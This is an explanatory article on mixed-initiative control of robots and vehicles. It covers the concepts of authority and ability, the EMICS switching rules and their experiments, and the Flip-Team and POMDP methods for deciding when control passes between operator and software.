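# Dynamic allocation of control between humans and machines in mixed-initiative systems

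## What does it mean for people and machines to share control?

In a mixed-initiative system, either a person or a machine can initiate a change in who controls a task while it is under way. Engineers have built such systems for cars, aircraft, software assistants and remotely operated robots. Several of the field's basic terms, such as "control", "authority" and "autonomy", have narrower meanings than in ordinary speech.

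When a rescue team sends a robot into a collapsed building, an operator outside watches a video feed from its camera and a map drawn from its laser scanner. She can drive the robot with a joystick, which is called teleoperation, or click a point on the map and let the navigation software plan a path and steer around obstacles. Each of these modes is a level of autonomy, which sets how much the robot does by itself. Switching between them passes control between the operator and the software, which is called a transfer of control. If the software switches to autonomous driving and the operator takes the joystick back, her action is an override. Arbitration is the procedure that decides whose input is followed when the operator's and the software's differ. A cycle of repeated overrides is called a conflict for control.

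Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, recall that the people who drove search robots at the World Trade Center in 2001 were short of sleep, had little sensor information because of dust and poor light, and made mistakes. At Fukushima in 2011, nuclear plant workers in hazmat suits drove robots for many hours after only brief training. The robots had various autonomous capabilities, but the people in charge did not trust these and used only teleoperation.

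### Authority, ability, responsibility and control

Ability is having the means to do the job, including skill, time, attention and usable sensor data. Authority is the right, granted by the design or by rules, to control the task or to change who controls it. Control is actual influence on what the robot does. Responsibility is the duty someone has beforehand and the blame they may face afterwards. In *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019) hold that authority should be in place before anyone exercises control. In *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues connect the same four concepts to accountability and to "meaningful human control", which roughly means human influence over AI-based systems that is more than nominal.

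In the rescue robot example, the operator or the robot can easily have some of ability, authority, control and responsibility without the others. The Fukushima robots had some ability to drive themselves but no authority to do so. If a team leader distracts the operator with a question while she is using the joystick, she keeps her authority but loses much of her ability, and the robot sits idle. If the radio link drops, she keeps her authority and skill but loses control. On a slow link, the navigation software can have control without authority for a second or two after she switches to the joystick, because it is still driving toward the last point she clicked. If the robot knocks over a prop while navigating alone, the inquiry may well hold her responsible for a movement she did not steer.

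A common design rule is that no person or machine should have more responsibility than their authority covers, or more authority than their ability covers. This is hard to follow because ability can change from minute to minute, while people usually settle authority and responsibility in advance. The operator's beliefs about who is in control also matter, because if the operator thinks the software is driving while it is waiting for joystick input, neither of them is driving.

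Authority is often even vaguer with today's AI agents. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, observe that users tend to state the outcome they want and leave the allocation of authority implicit. In their example, a user who asks an assistant to organise a busy week may be happy for it to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting, without having mentioned either.

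### What a designer can choose

The allocation of control may be fixed or may change during the task. Chiou and colleagues mention a search robot, built by Nielsen's group, that kept the level of autonomy it started with for the whole run. If the allocation can change, the design must specify who can start a change. In a human-initiative system, only the person can, though the software may suggest a switch. In a machine-initiated system, only the software can. In a mixed-initiative system, either can.

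Allocating control is a separate choice from deciding how the two agents then act. Under traded control, one agent at a time has full control, as with the joystick and the map click. Under shared control, both act at once and the system combines their inputs. Flemisch and colleagues explain shared control with the example of two people carrying a table. Each feels the other's pull, and the table's path depends on both. If a robotic wagon that steers away from obstacles replaces one of them, the person and the machine share control in the same sense.

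For a robot's velocity commands the combination can be a weighted average. Let U be the operator's command, P the command that the software predicts would serve her goal, and a a number between 0 and 1. The robot then executes

(1 − a) · U + a · P

The software's share of control, a, ranges from 0, which is teleoperation, to 1, where the software drives alone. Between these values, a typically rises as the operator's command departs further from the goal the software has inferred for her.

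Shared and traded control can also be combined. Flemisch and colleagues describe a driving scheme called H-Mode, after the horse and its rider. With a "tight rein" the driver has about 80% of the control and the car 20%, with a "loose rein" the shares are reversed, and in a third mode the car has all of it. Driver and car share control in the first two modes, and trade one distribution for another when the mode changes. Flemisch and colleagues also count supervisory control, in which a person watches and steps in when needed, as a special form of traded control. Its weakness is the delay when the person steps in. A driver taking over from an automated car needs some time to move hands and feet back to the controls, and more to work out what is happening on the road. A driver who has had a hand on the wheel throughout, and has felt the automation steer, can skip some of that.

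Chiou and colleagues think shared control is only loosely a kind of mixed initiative. In most blending systems, the software adjusts the operator's command, the operator has no say in how, and the level of autonomy never changes. They treat shared control as another level of autonomy that a mixed-initiative system might switch into. This usage seems clearer because it separates who may start a change in level from how inputs combine.

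### Levels of autonomy

Jiang and Arkin, in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, a survey from 2015, describe an architecture with four levels for robots in hazardous places. Applied to the rescue robot, a scale of that kind looks like this:

| Level | What the operator does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Steers throughout | Passes commands to the wheels |
| Safe mode | Steers throughout | Prevents collisions |
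| Shared mode | Gives occasional directions | Drives and avoids obstacles |
| Full autonomy | Sets a destination | Plans the path and drives |

Other scales classify control by the kind of instruction the person gives. *MOSAIC* (2026), a framework for teams of different robots, has a driver level for direct teleoperation, a task level where the operator sends a robot to a chosen pose or triggers a ready-made behaviour, and a mission level where robots work through points of interest by themselves. The robots run autonomously whenever they can and drop to a lower level when they need help. At some points of interest, for instance, a robot suspends its mission and waits for the operator to pick a good position for a measurement.

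A single level of automation may not describe a whole system, because people and machines can control different tasks within it. A robot may drive itself while a person controls its arm manually, and software may gather and analyse information on its own but leave the decision to a person.

### From fixed lists to mixed initiative

Early work looked for a permanent division of labour between people and machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, writing about air traffic control, listed what people did better (noticing patterns, improvising, judging) and what machines did better (responding fast, repeating a task exactly). A designer could use the list to decide which functions to assign to each.

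In 1978, in work on undersea robots, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank treated control as a matter of degree rather than a choice between person and machine. Their scale had ten levels, ranging from the person doing everything to the computer deciding everything and ignoring the person. At levels in between, the computer suggests an action, carries it out if the person approves, or carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time. Mirsky and colleagues still cite the scale as the canonical example. However, the scale includes no rule for when to change levels. Researchers studying adaptive automation took up that problem by letting the level change during work as demands on the person rose and fell.

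Jiang and Arkin trace the term "mixed-initiative" to Jaime Carbonell, who used it in 1970 for a teaching program that held a dialogue with students. The term spread in the 1990s, during a public argument over whether software agents should take over users' chores or users should keep direct control through graphical interfaces. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a 1999 set of essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, offered a middle way, a flexible strategy in which person and computer each contribute what they are best suited to at the most appropriate time. David Kortenkamp and colleagues had already applied the idea to robots in 1997, as a way of planning tasks with traded control.

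Jiang and Arkin found these definitions too loose for robots. Their definition covers teams in which humans and robots seize initiative from each other, or give it up, during a mission. Initiative here means any element of the mission, from the motion of the wheels to the choice of goals, and it is "mixed only when each member is authorized to intervene and seize control". This condition excludes two systems that their designers had described as mixed-initiative. In one rescue system, the robot searched for victims and the operator drove, and neither could take over the other's part. In the planning software for the Mars Exploration Rovers, the user triggered every planning operation. Of the sixteen systems that Jiang and Arkin classified, eight did not meet the condition and only one let both sides seize every element.

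*A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined twenty years of data-analysis tools and found no consensus on what "mixed-initiative" means, despite the stricter definition.

### What sets off a change

Chiou and colleagues found that operators switched between levels of autonomy after performance dropped, when they expected it to drop, or merely to return the robot to the level they liked best. In the second case, an operator sees noise in the sensor data and takes the joystick before the robot gets lost.

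Software needs an explicit trigger to shift control. It can react directly to an event, such as an obstacle or a lost connection. It can track task performance, as Chiou and colleagues' switcher does by comparing the robot's speed toward its goal with the speed an idealised planner recommends. It can estimate the person's state, and *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) lists heart activity, skin conductance, brain signals and gaze among the possible inputs. It can also predict outcomes and choose the allocation with the lowest expected cost. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) does this with a model that includes how likely the person is to override. Eric Horvitz's rule for software assistants is similar, comparing the expected value of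 acting with that of holding back. Designers also combine triggers, and *Flip Co-op* (2025) mentions communication delays, workload and trust as well.

### Why a fixed allocation fails

Suppose the person and the machine would each make progress at a rate that varies over time. A fixed allocation keeps one of them in control throughout, while a perfect switcher always gives control to whichever would progress faster at that moment. Ignoring the time and attention that transfers take, perfect switching never does worse than either fixed allocation, and it does better than both if the lead changes. Once transfers are counted, a fixed allocation is the right choice if one agent is faster throughout, or if the lead changes too briefly for the gain to make up for the transfer.

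In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) deliberately made the lead change between operator and software. Volunteers took a simulated robot through a maze and back. In one zone, the researchers added noise to the laser readings to hamper the navigation software. In another, they gave the operator ten cards, each showing two three-dimensional objects, and asked whether the two were the same object rotated or mirror images. The cards took priority over driving. The 23 people with usable data each completed the course three times: with the joystick only, with autonomous navigation only (apart from brief joystick rescues when the robot got stuck), and with a button to switch between them. The score was the time in seconds plus ten for each collision, so lower was better.

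| Mode | Time (s) | Collisions | Score | Perceived workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | 429.6 | 2.43 | 453.9 | 47.8 |
| Autonomy only | 483.9 | 0.61 | 490.0 | 35.2 |
| Operator switches | 413.6 | 0.57 | 419.2 | 41.4 |

Switching between joystick control and autonomy scored better than using either alone. It was only about 4% faster than the joystick, and slightly more than half of its advantage in score came from the collision penalty. People also found switching harder work than leaving the robot in autonomy, perhaps because they had to decide when to switch.

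The set-up favored switching. The two handicaps never overlapped, so one agent was always fit to take over, whereas in a real ruin the dust that interferes with the laser may also block the camera's view. The volunteers had also trained with both handicaps and had enough attention to spare to press a button. The main argument for letting the software start the transfer is that an operator too absorbed in an emergency to drive may also be too absorbed to hand over the driving. To do that well, the software would have to distinguish an operator who is struggling from one who has stopped the robot on purpose to look at something.

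## How can simple rules decide when control changes hands?

In the 2016 maze experiment, only the operator could switch between the joystick and autonomous driving. Chiou and colleagues later let the software switch too, using a program they called the Expert-guided Mixed-Initiative Control Switcher (EMICS). It applies three short rules to the gap between the robot's speed and the speed an idealised planner recommends. Two years before the 2019 paper on EMICS, Chiou's doctoral thesis, *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation* (2017), described the program and two experiments that tested it.

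### Measuring the robot's progress

The "expert" is a navigation planner that runs in the background. It uses the robot's position, its goal and a map of the building to work out the shortest feasible path and how fast the robot should be moving along it. Because the planner has no information about obstacles missing from the map, this speed is an upper limit on what the robot could manage.

At each update, EMICS subtracts the robot's actual speed, s_R, from the speed the expert recommends, s_E:

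e_t = s_E − s_R

Robots often slow down for a moment without being in trouble, so EMICS smooths these differences into a running average, the goal-directed motion error:

E_t = α · e_t + (1 − α) · E_(t−1)

α is the weight given to the newest reading. When α is 0.06, the newest reading contributes 6% and the previous average 94%, so one bad reading barely changes the average but a long run of them changes it substantially.

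To find a good value for α, the researchers replayed their recordings of the 2016 trials through a very simple switcher, which changed the level of autonomy whenever the error passed a threshold. They tried many combinations of α and threshold. A combination scored badly if its switches came much earlier or later than the operator's. The 2021 journal version by Chiou and colleagues also specifies a penalty for every switch more than five seconds away from any of the operator's. The best combination was an α of 0.06 and a threshold of 0.07 metres per second.

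These numbers describe when people switched, which may not be when they should have. Some switches only reflected an operator's preferred level. According to Chiou's thesis, one operator switched 37 times in a single run, briefly taking the joystick wherever the robot seemed to handle a sharp corner badly.

### Turning the error into a decision

In a pilot test, the simple threshold switcher changed who had control so often that the researchers judged it intrusive and impractical, and they replaced the threshold with fuzzy rules.

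The terms in a fuzzy rule can be partly true, so the rule can apply to any degree between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary rule either applies or does not. In EMICS, an error of 0.07 m/s is "medium" to degree 0.67 and "large" to degree 0.25. The researchers used the threshold from the 2016 data to set the range for "large", and chose the other ranges by judgement so that neighbouring terms would overlap.

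| Term | Fully true (m/s) | Partly true (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Small error | 0 to 0.035 | 0.035 to 0.06 |
| Medium error | 0.055 to 0.065 | 0.045 to 0.055 and 0.065 to 0.08 |
| Large error | 0.085 to 0.1 | 0.065 to 0.085 |
| Reversing | Backward at 0.03 or more | Backward at 0.02 to 0.03 |

The error scale ends at 0.1 m/s even though the robot can drive at 0.4 m/s. The robot cannot change its speed by more than 0.1 m/s at a time, so the expert never recommends a bigger change.

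There are three rules:

1. If the error is small or medium, stay at the current level.
2. If the error is large and the robot is not reversing, switch.
3. If the error is large and the robot is reversing, stay.

"And" takes the lower of two degrees, and "or" takes the higher. The system then chooses the decision with the stronger support. The third rule covers an operator who is backing the robot out of a corner, which is the right thing to do even though it looks like terrible progress.

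Suppose an operator lets go of the joystick to answer a set of mental-rotation cards while the goal is still some way ahead. The robot stands still, the expert recommends 0.1 m/s, and so every raw reading is 0.1. Starting from an average of zero, the error builds up like this:

| Updates since the stop | Error (m/s) | Small | Medium | Large | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.046 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0 | Stay |
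| 20 | 0.071 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Stay |
| 21 | 0.073 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.39 | Stay |
| 22 | 0.074 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.47 | Switch |

At ten updates a second, the robot would start driving itself a little over two seconds after the operator let go.

The old threshold of 0.07 m/s would have triggered a switch at update 20, only two updates sooner. When the robot is not reversing, the fuzzy rules therefore act like a threshold of about 0.074 m/s, barely higher than the one that failed. The exception for reversing probably made more difference than the fuzziness did.

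The second rule switches control whenever the robot stalls, regardless of who is in control or what the operator and the software are doing. If the operator is driving, the software takes over, and if the software is driving, the operator gets control back.

### Two assumptions and a misread pause

Such a rule works only if the operator is willing to take or give up control whenever EMICS switches, and if the agent that receives control can fix whatever went wrong. Chiou and colleagues state both assumptions, and both failed when they moved from a simulated maze to a physical robot in a real building.

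Operators there had to send the robot to the centre of an office and identify a hazard sign from that spot. Some drove closer to the sign instead, to read its letters or get better light on it, but the expert planner's goal was still the centre of the office. A robot stopped in front of the sign, away from that goal, produces the same readings as the neglected robot in the example above. The raw error is 0.1 at every update, and on the twenty-second update EMICS switches to autonomy and the robot drives off toward the centre of the room.

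The operator is unwilling to hand over control because she is busy reading the sign, and the software cannot do better because it has the wrong goal. She takes the joystick back and returns to the sign, and the error starts to build again. After every switch, EMICS restarts its average and cannot switch again for a couple of seconds. The researchers found that this delay was too short to prevent a conflict for control, and reading a sign can easily take longer.

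A longer delay would also leave a neglected robot idle for longer. The speed data cannot distinguish the two cases, so a better switcher needs other information, such as where the operator now wants to go or whether she is paying attention.

### The test in simulation

The 2016 experiment supplied the baseline for EMICS. Chiou and colleagues reported large effect sizes for completion time and the combined score, with eta squared (the share of variation in the results associated with the control mode) at 0.61 and 0.47. The card task showed no such benefit. Operators took 39 to 42 seconds over a set of ten cards in all three modes, compared with 33 seconds when they had no robot to look after, and their error rates did not differ significantly.

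Seven months later, 16 of the 24 volunteers came back to the same simulated maze. Each did one run in which both the volunteer and EMICS could switch control, and one in which only EMICS could. Chiou and colleagues compared these runs with the same people's results from 2016, when only the operator could switch.

| Who could switch | Time (s) | Collisions | Score | Perceived workload | Switches |
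|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 418.5 | 0.63 | 424.8 | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Operator and EMICS | 374.2 | 0.38 | 378.0 | 33.2 | 13.6 |
| EMICS only | 392.3 | 0.81 | 400.4 | 28.9 | 3.1 |

Mixed initiative was 11% faster than operator-only switching (η² = 0.56). Operators also finished their cards in 34.5 seconds rather than 40, about as quickly as they did without a robot. Collisions and card errors did not differ significantly.

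These are big improvements, but they may reflect practice, because everyone did the operator-only run first and used EMICS only after they had learned the maze. In the mixed-initiative runs, EMICS made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches on average, and it made none for four of the 16 people. So few interventions seem unlikely to have saved 44 seconds.

The runs in which only EMICS could switch are better evidence. The volunteers could not use any skill they had gained at switching, yet they beat their 2016 times by 26 seconds, with far fewer switches. But they may have become better at driving the robot and answering the cards. The researchers also suggest that people relaxed because they expected EMICS to step in. One volunteer said of ignoring the robot completely that "at least it will do something meaningful". This reassurance would be a benefit even in a run where EMICS never switched, but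 the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of practice.

### The test on a physical robot

The second experiment took place on part of a floor in the researchers' computer science building, with a long corridor and offices to search. Twelve volunteers, eight of whom had been in an earlier experiment, drove a real robot from another room. They looked for hazard signs and for victims, represented by stuffed animals (a meerkat for a living victim, a teddy bear for a dead one). When they left each search area, they had to mark their finds on a paper floor plan. An unmapped box narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and the WiFi was weak in one office.

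Each volunteer did three runs, and this time the researchers rotated the order.

| Control mode | Time (s) | Collisions | Score | Perceived workload | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | 366.3 | 0.25 | 368.8 | 38.9 | None |
| Operator switches | 327.9 | 0.08 | 328.8 | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| Operator and EMICS switch | 349.5 | 0.08 | 350.3 | 29.9 | 15.1 |

Operator-only switching clearly beat the joystick, which confirms the 2016 result in a more realistic setting. Mixed initiative fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. Eta squared for the score was 0.44, mostly because of the gap between the joystick and operator-only switching. Collisions, time spent on the floor plans and errors on them did not differ significantly.

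Chiou and colleagues mainly blame the conflict over control. The maze had one route and operators had no reason to leave it, so the expert's idea of good driving matched theirs. In the offices, operators explored, and some struggled with the narrow doorway, where EMICS could interrupt them mid-manoeuvre. Several said they generally trusted EMICS but sometimes found it intrusive.

The switch counts fit this account. EMICS made 3.4 switches per run, leaving 11.7 by the operators, compared with 9.1 when only the operators could switch. The 2.6 extra switches are roughly what we would expect if operators reversed most of EMICS's switches, although averages cannot show whether they did. Runs with more EMICS switches also took longer (a correlation of 0.68). Conflict may have slowed operators down, or operators who were already slow may have triggered EMICS more often.

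I would not put the whole difference between the experiments down to conflict, however.

Rotating the order also removed the practice advantage EMICS had in simulation. With 12 people, a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

### Checking whether the operator is available

*Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control* (Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues, 2021) addresses the second assumption, that whoever receives control can use it. The original rules don't consider the operator's state, so they can give control of a robot with a failing laser to an operator who is busy with something else.

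Their version adds an ordinary webcam on top of the operator's screen. A neural network estimates how far the operator's head is turned to the left or right, and the program smooths that angle the way it smooths the motion error. If the head is turned away from the screen, the program treats the operator as unavailable, and new rules override the old ones to keep the robot in autonomy or switch it to autonomy. The researchers preferred head pose to eye tracking because it needs no special equipment and head turns are easier to detect.

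Eight people tried both versions in simulation, with the sensor noise and the mental-rotation task overlapping. Under the original EMICS, the noise made the robot switch to teleoperation while people were busy with the task, and some of them complained. The new version did not make these switches. Its averages were slightly better on several measures, with 8.5 correct answers rather than 7.6, a workload of 30.4 rather than 34.9, and 5.5 switches rather than 6.4. Driving times were almost identical (243.5 and 242 seconds). None of the differences was statistically significant, so the experiment shows only that the idea is workable.

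Tracking head pose also doesn't prevent the program from misreading a pause. An operator studying a hazard sign through the robot's camera is looking straight at the screen, so the program counts her as available, falls back on rules much like the old ones, and can still take control from her. It also can't detect an operator who is facing the screen but thinking about something else.

### How much training do operators need?

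In *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2023) set out to measure the practice effect that had made the results of the first EMICS experiment harder to interpret. Ten people used operator-only switching and ten used EMICS. Everyone trained for 20 to 25 minutes, until they could complete an obstacle course within the time limit and without a collision, and then did the same simulated search five times.

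| Group | First run (s) | Fifth run (s) | Experienced operator (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator switches | 290.8 | 280.1 | 273 |
| Operator and EMICS switch | 291.5 | 281.6 | 272 |

Both groups became about 10 seconds faster, and both were still significantly slower than one of the experimenters, who knew the robot well. After about an hour and a quarter, they had not reached a plateau. The study therefore doesn't establish how much training is enough, only that even a fairly simple driving task takes more than this. The researchers suggest tracking performance during training and starting the real test only once performance has levelled off.

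The groups did not differ significantly in driving time, collisions or workload. Chiou and colleagues concluded that learning partly explained the earlier success of EMICS. They seem right that it was only part of the explanation, because a gain of 3% to 4% over five runs is much smaller than the 11% in the first experiment. But the two figures are hard to compare, because the arenas differed and the 2023 volunteers left the robot in autonomy for most of the time, so they had less practice at driving.

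They also report that the EMICS group got better at the mental-rotation task, perhaps because people learned to rely on the switcher. The group improved from 6.6 correct answers to 8.5, but the 6.6 came from a baseline test without the robot, and the change between the first and fifth runs was not significant. The other group also had less room to improve because it had scored 9 at baseline.

EMICS had few chances to be useful in this test, because the noise and the mental-rotation task never overlapped and people knew both were coming. None of these experiments tested a lost connection or an incapacitated operator, the cases in which a person cannot switch control at all.

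More recent studies by other researchers have tried to separate the effects of practice from those of assistance. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) assigned 30 operators of a two-armed robot to three groups, so that nobody could get better at one condition by practising another. With only ten people in each group, however, a few talented operators could shift the average. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) examined how experience affects the timing of interventions. Everyone watched the same recorded run of a simulated robot until they stepped in, which they could do only once, so differences in timing could not come from the robot's behaviour.

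### What has happened since

*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (Arie, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2025) compared operator-only with robot-only switching in a simulated office. When the robot did the switching, the work was more efficient and less demanding than when people did it themselves, but they were less aware of what was going on around the robot. The EMICS studies had not measured this drawback directly. Floor plans from the physical EMICS experiment had 1.5 errors per run under mixed initiative and 0.83 under operator-only switching, which is consistent with the 2025 finding, although the difference was not significant. An operator who is less aware of the situation is also less able to take over when the software can't continue, so the 2025 finding bears on the second assumption too.

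Operators' unwillingness to use autonomy also remains a problem. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025), operators could change the level of autonomy whenever they liked, and one never used autonomy because she had "zero trust in any robot system". The researchers reasonably excluded her data, but with an operator like her, EMICS would probably have caused a conflict every time it switched to autonomy.

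The Birmingham researchers have moved beyond a single measure of speed. QMUL's *Publications* page for Chiou lists a 2021 study of trust and locus of control and, from 2022, a hierarchical mixed-initiative framework and a method for negotiating control. In *Robot triage and variable autonomy for Human-Robot teaming*, a thesis supervised by Stolkin and Chiou, Ramesh (2025) estimates a robot's "health" from several signs of trouble. The thesis also addresses how software can decide which robot an operator should help first when several need help at once.

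EMICS itself became the benchmark for later systems. It responds only after progress has dropped. *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems* (Ramesh, Braun and colleagues, 2023) compared it with a predictive switcher, which chooses a level of autonomy for each stretch of the route in advance. In data from 14 people, the predictive switcher led to fewer conflicts for control than EMICS, but the robot did not finish significantly faster.

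## How can the best moment to switch be calculated?

EMICS switches control when the robot has lost too much speed. It does not account for the disruption caused by the switch itself or for how long the new arrangement is likely to last, and either can make a sensible-looking switch a bad choice.

Suppose each step of a task causes 5 units of loss, such as delay or damage, with the software in control and 3 with the operator in control. A transfer to the operator adds 8 units, because she has to stop what she is doing and work out where the robot is. Her control saves 2 units per step, so handing over to her reduces the total loss only if she keeps control for more than four steps.

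A designer cannot know in advance how long the human will keep control. If control has a chance q of reverting to the software at the end of each step, the human keeps it for 1/q steps on average and saves 2/q units. The transfer itself loses 8 units, so it is worthwhile only when q is below 0.25. When q is 0.2, the human keeps control for an average of five steps and saves 10 units. When q is 0.3, the averages fall to about 3.3 steps and 6.7 units, which is too little to make up for the loss.

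A transfer that is beneficial on average can still result in a loss more often than a gain. When q is 0.2, control reverts within three steps 49% of the time, and the transfer lasts five steps or more only 41% of the time. A few long transfers make up for many short ones, so a designer who mainly wants to avoid bad runs might reasonably reject this transfer.

In real tasks, costs change from step to step, waiting is also an option, and the person may not act as predicted.

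### Flip-Team: planning around the chance of an override

In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Sandeep Banik and Naira Hovakimyan extend this kind of calculation to a whole task. Their method, Flip-Team, describes the system at each step by physical quantities, such as height and speed, and by a label for who is in control. Including this label lets the software plan transfers of control the same way it plans movements.

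The label changes according to fixed rules:

| In control now | What happens | In control next |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The person does nothing | Software |
| Software | The person tries to override and the software has not offered control | Person with probability p, otherwise software |
| Software | The software offers control and the person takes it | Person |
| Person | Both agree to a transfer | Software |
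| Person | Anything else | Person |

The software cannot take control from the person without her agreement, or give it to her unless she acts. The number p, her override propensity, is the likelihood that she uses her authority to override. It stands in for trust, fatigue and workload, which are not modelled directly.

Banik and Hovakimyan call this a team problem because the person and the software share a single cost. Each step adds a cost for the state of the system, which depends on who is in control. It also adds *h* if the person acts to change control and *a* if the software does. *h* represents things like the person's effort in switching attention, and it applies even if the override fails.

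The calculation runs backward from the last step, where the cost of ending in each state is known. At every earlier step, let D be the expected future cost of leaving the software in control minus that of having the person in control. While the software has control, the team has three options worth comparing:

- Leaving things alone saves nothing and costs nothing.
- An attempted override saves p · D on average and costs h.
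- An agreed transfer saves D and costs h + a.

An override beats doing nothing when D is above h/p, and it beats an agreed transfer when D is below a/(1 − p). Both can be true only if

p ≥ h / (h + a)

This critical threshold is 0.6 if h is 0.3 and a is 0.2. With those values, an operator with a p of 0.7 should leave the software in control while D is below 0.43, override it between 0.43 and 0.67, and agree a transfer above 0.67. For an operator with a p of 0.3, an override is never the best option, and an agreed transfer is worthwhile once D exceeds 0.5. The threshold depends only on h and a, so how badly the software is flying affects whether a transfer is worthwhile, but not whether an override can ever be the best way to make one.

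The published theorem differs from this on one point. For the operator with a p of 0.3, its conditions bring in the agreed transfer at a D of about 0.29. This looks like a slip, because the paper's own table gives the transfer a cost of 0.5.

In the version Banik and Hovakimyan solve, all the costs grow with the square of the system's distance from its target, so the software can work out a schedule of switches in advance, however many physical variables there are. But this also makes the cost of a transfer almost zero when the system is close to its target, which seems wrong for a cost that is supposed to include a person's attention.

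A more serious weakness is that the model assumes the person hesitates only over overrides. She always accepts an agreed transfer that the plan calls for, even if her p is 0.3 because she is tired or distracted. The model's predictions are therefore most optimistic for the transfers that matter most when an operator is not paying attention.

### Estimating how likely she is to override

Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating p by counting. For each time step, the software calculates how often the person overrode in earlier runs in which it had control and was not offering it. If she overrode in 4 of 16 runs, the estimate is 0.25. Within a single run, the software can instead keep a running average like the one in EMICS, counting each step as 1 if she overrode and 0 if she did not. If the newest step has a weight of 10%, an estimate of 0.5 falls to 0.17 after ten steps without an override.

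Banik and Hovakimyan suggest alerting the operator or making it easier for her to take over if the estimate is below the threshold. If it is consistently above the threshold, they suggest she may be intervening too much and designers could build her trust in the software. The second suggestion doesn't follow from the threshold, since a p above it only means overriding can be worthwhile.

Counting also doesn't distinguish an operator who leaves the software alone because it is flying well from one who has fallen asleep. To separate them, the estimate would have to depend on the situation, for instance on how close the aircraft is to a limit. Banik and Hovakimyan leave that to future work.

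### The quadrotor test

The test of Flip-Team used a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that could only move up and down and had three seconds, divided into 30 steps, to reach a target height. A second automatic controller stood in for the human and was tuned to reach the target faster but use more resources. Its p was 0.3 for the first nine steps, 0.7 during the main descent and 0.4 near the end.

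Banik and Hovakimyan compared four strategies over 1,000 random starts. The "error threshold" strategy gave control to the simulated human whenever the tracking error exceeded 1.0.

| Strategy | Total cost | Switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always software | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Always human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Error threshold | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

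Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than that of constant human control and 11% lower than that of constant software control. The paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35% and 47%, which contradicts its table. The paper also describes the simulated human overriding from the start of the descent, when p was 0.3, although the threshold of 0.6 rules that out.

The poor result for the error threshold shows that switching on error alone can be worse than never switching. But Banik and Hovakimyan tried only one threshold, and another might have done better. Flip-Team also had the correct p and costs and did not use the online estimate, so the test shows what the method can gain when its model is exactly right. A real operator could not do much in three seconds either, given how long people take to get their bearings after a transfer.

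Flip-Team also makes the simplifying assumption that the person and the software share a single cost. The operator who stopped her robot to read a hazard sign had a goal that the software had not been given, and Flip-Team cannot represent such a goal. The earlier *Flip Co-op* relaxes this assumption by giving the person and the software partly different costs. To keep the problem solvable, it looks for a "potential function", a single quantity that captures both sides' incentives. Banik and Hovakimyan applied that framework to a vehicle following straight and curved stretches of a path.

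### When the operator's condition is hidden

Flip-Team represents the operator with a single number, while researchers at ISAE-SUPAERO, an aerospace engineering school in Toulouse, try to estimate the operator's condition during the task. Chanel, Roy and colleagues (2020) argue in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Automated Agents Teaming* that roles should depend on what each agent can do at the moment as well as on its usual skills. Software can often monitor a robot directly, but it has to infer a person's condition from unreliable signs.

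The Toulouse researchers handle this with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. "Markov" means what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

The main test case is a computer game in which a person and a robot have ten minutes to put out as many tree fires as they can. The robot has to recharge its battery, refill its water tank and avoid overheating. In automatic mode it does all this by itself, and in manual mode the operator drives it. In both modes the operator has to fill a leaky pool that supplies the robot's water.

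Angelotti, Lounis and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Risk-sensitive RL with Partial Observability to Enhance Performance in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned this game into a POMDP with a decision every ten seconds:

| Part of a POMDP | In the firefighting game |
|---|---|
| States | Manual or automatic mode, alarms on or off, and team performing well or badly (eight combinations), plus "game over" |
| Actions | Choose manual or automatic mode, with alarms on or off |
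| Observations | The mode and the alarm setting, which are certain, and an unreliable reading of performance |
| Transition probabilities | How likely each state is to follow from the current state and action |
| Observation probabilities | How likely each reading is in each state |
| Rewards | The average number of fires put out in ten seconds in each state |

A POMDP also has a starting belief, which is a probability for each state, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Solving it means finding a rule, called a policy, that gives an action for every possible belief and has the highest expected total reward.

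After each action and reading, the software updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

new belief in a state ∝ chance of the reading in that state × chance of being in that state after the last action

The second factor comes from the old belief and the transition probabilities. In the firefighting game, only performance is hidden, so the belief is a single number, the probability that the team is performing well.

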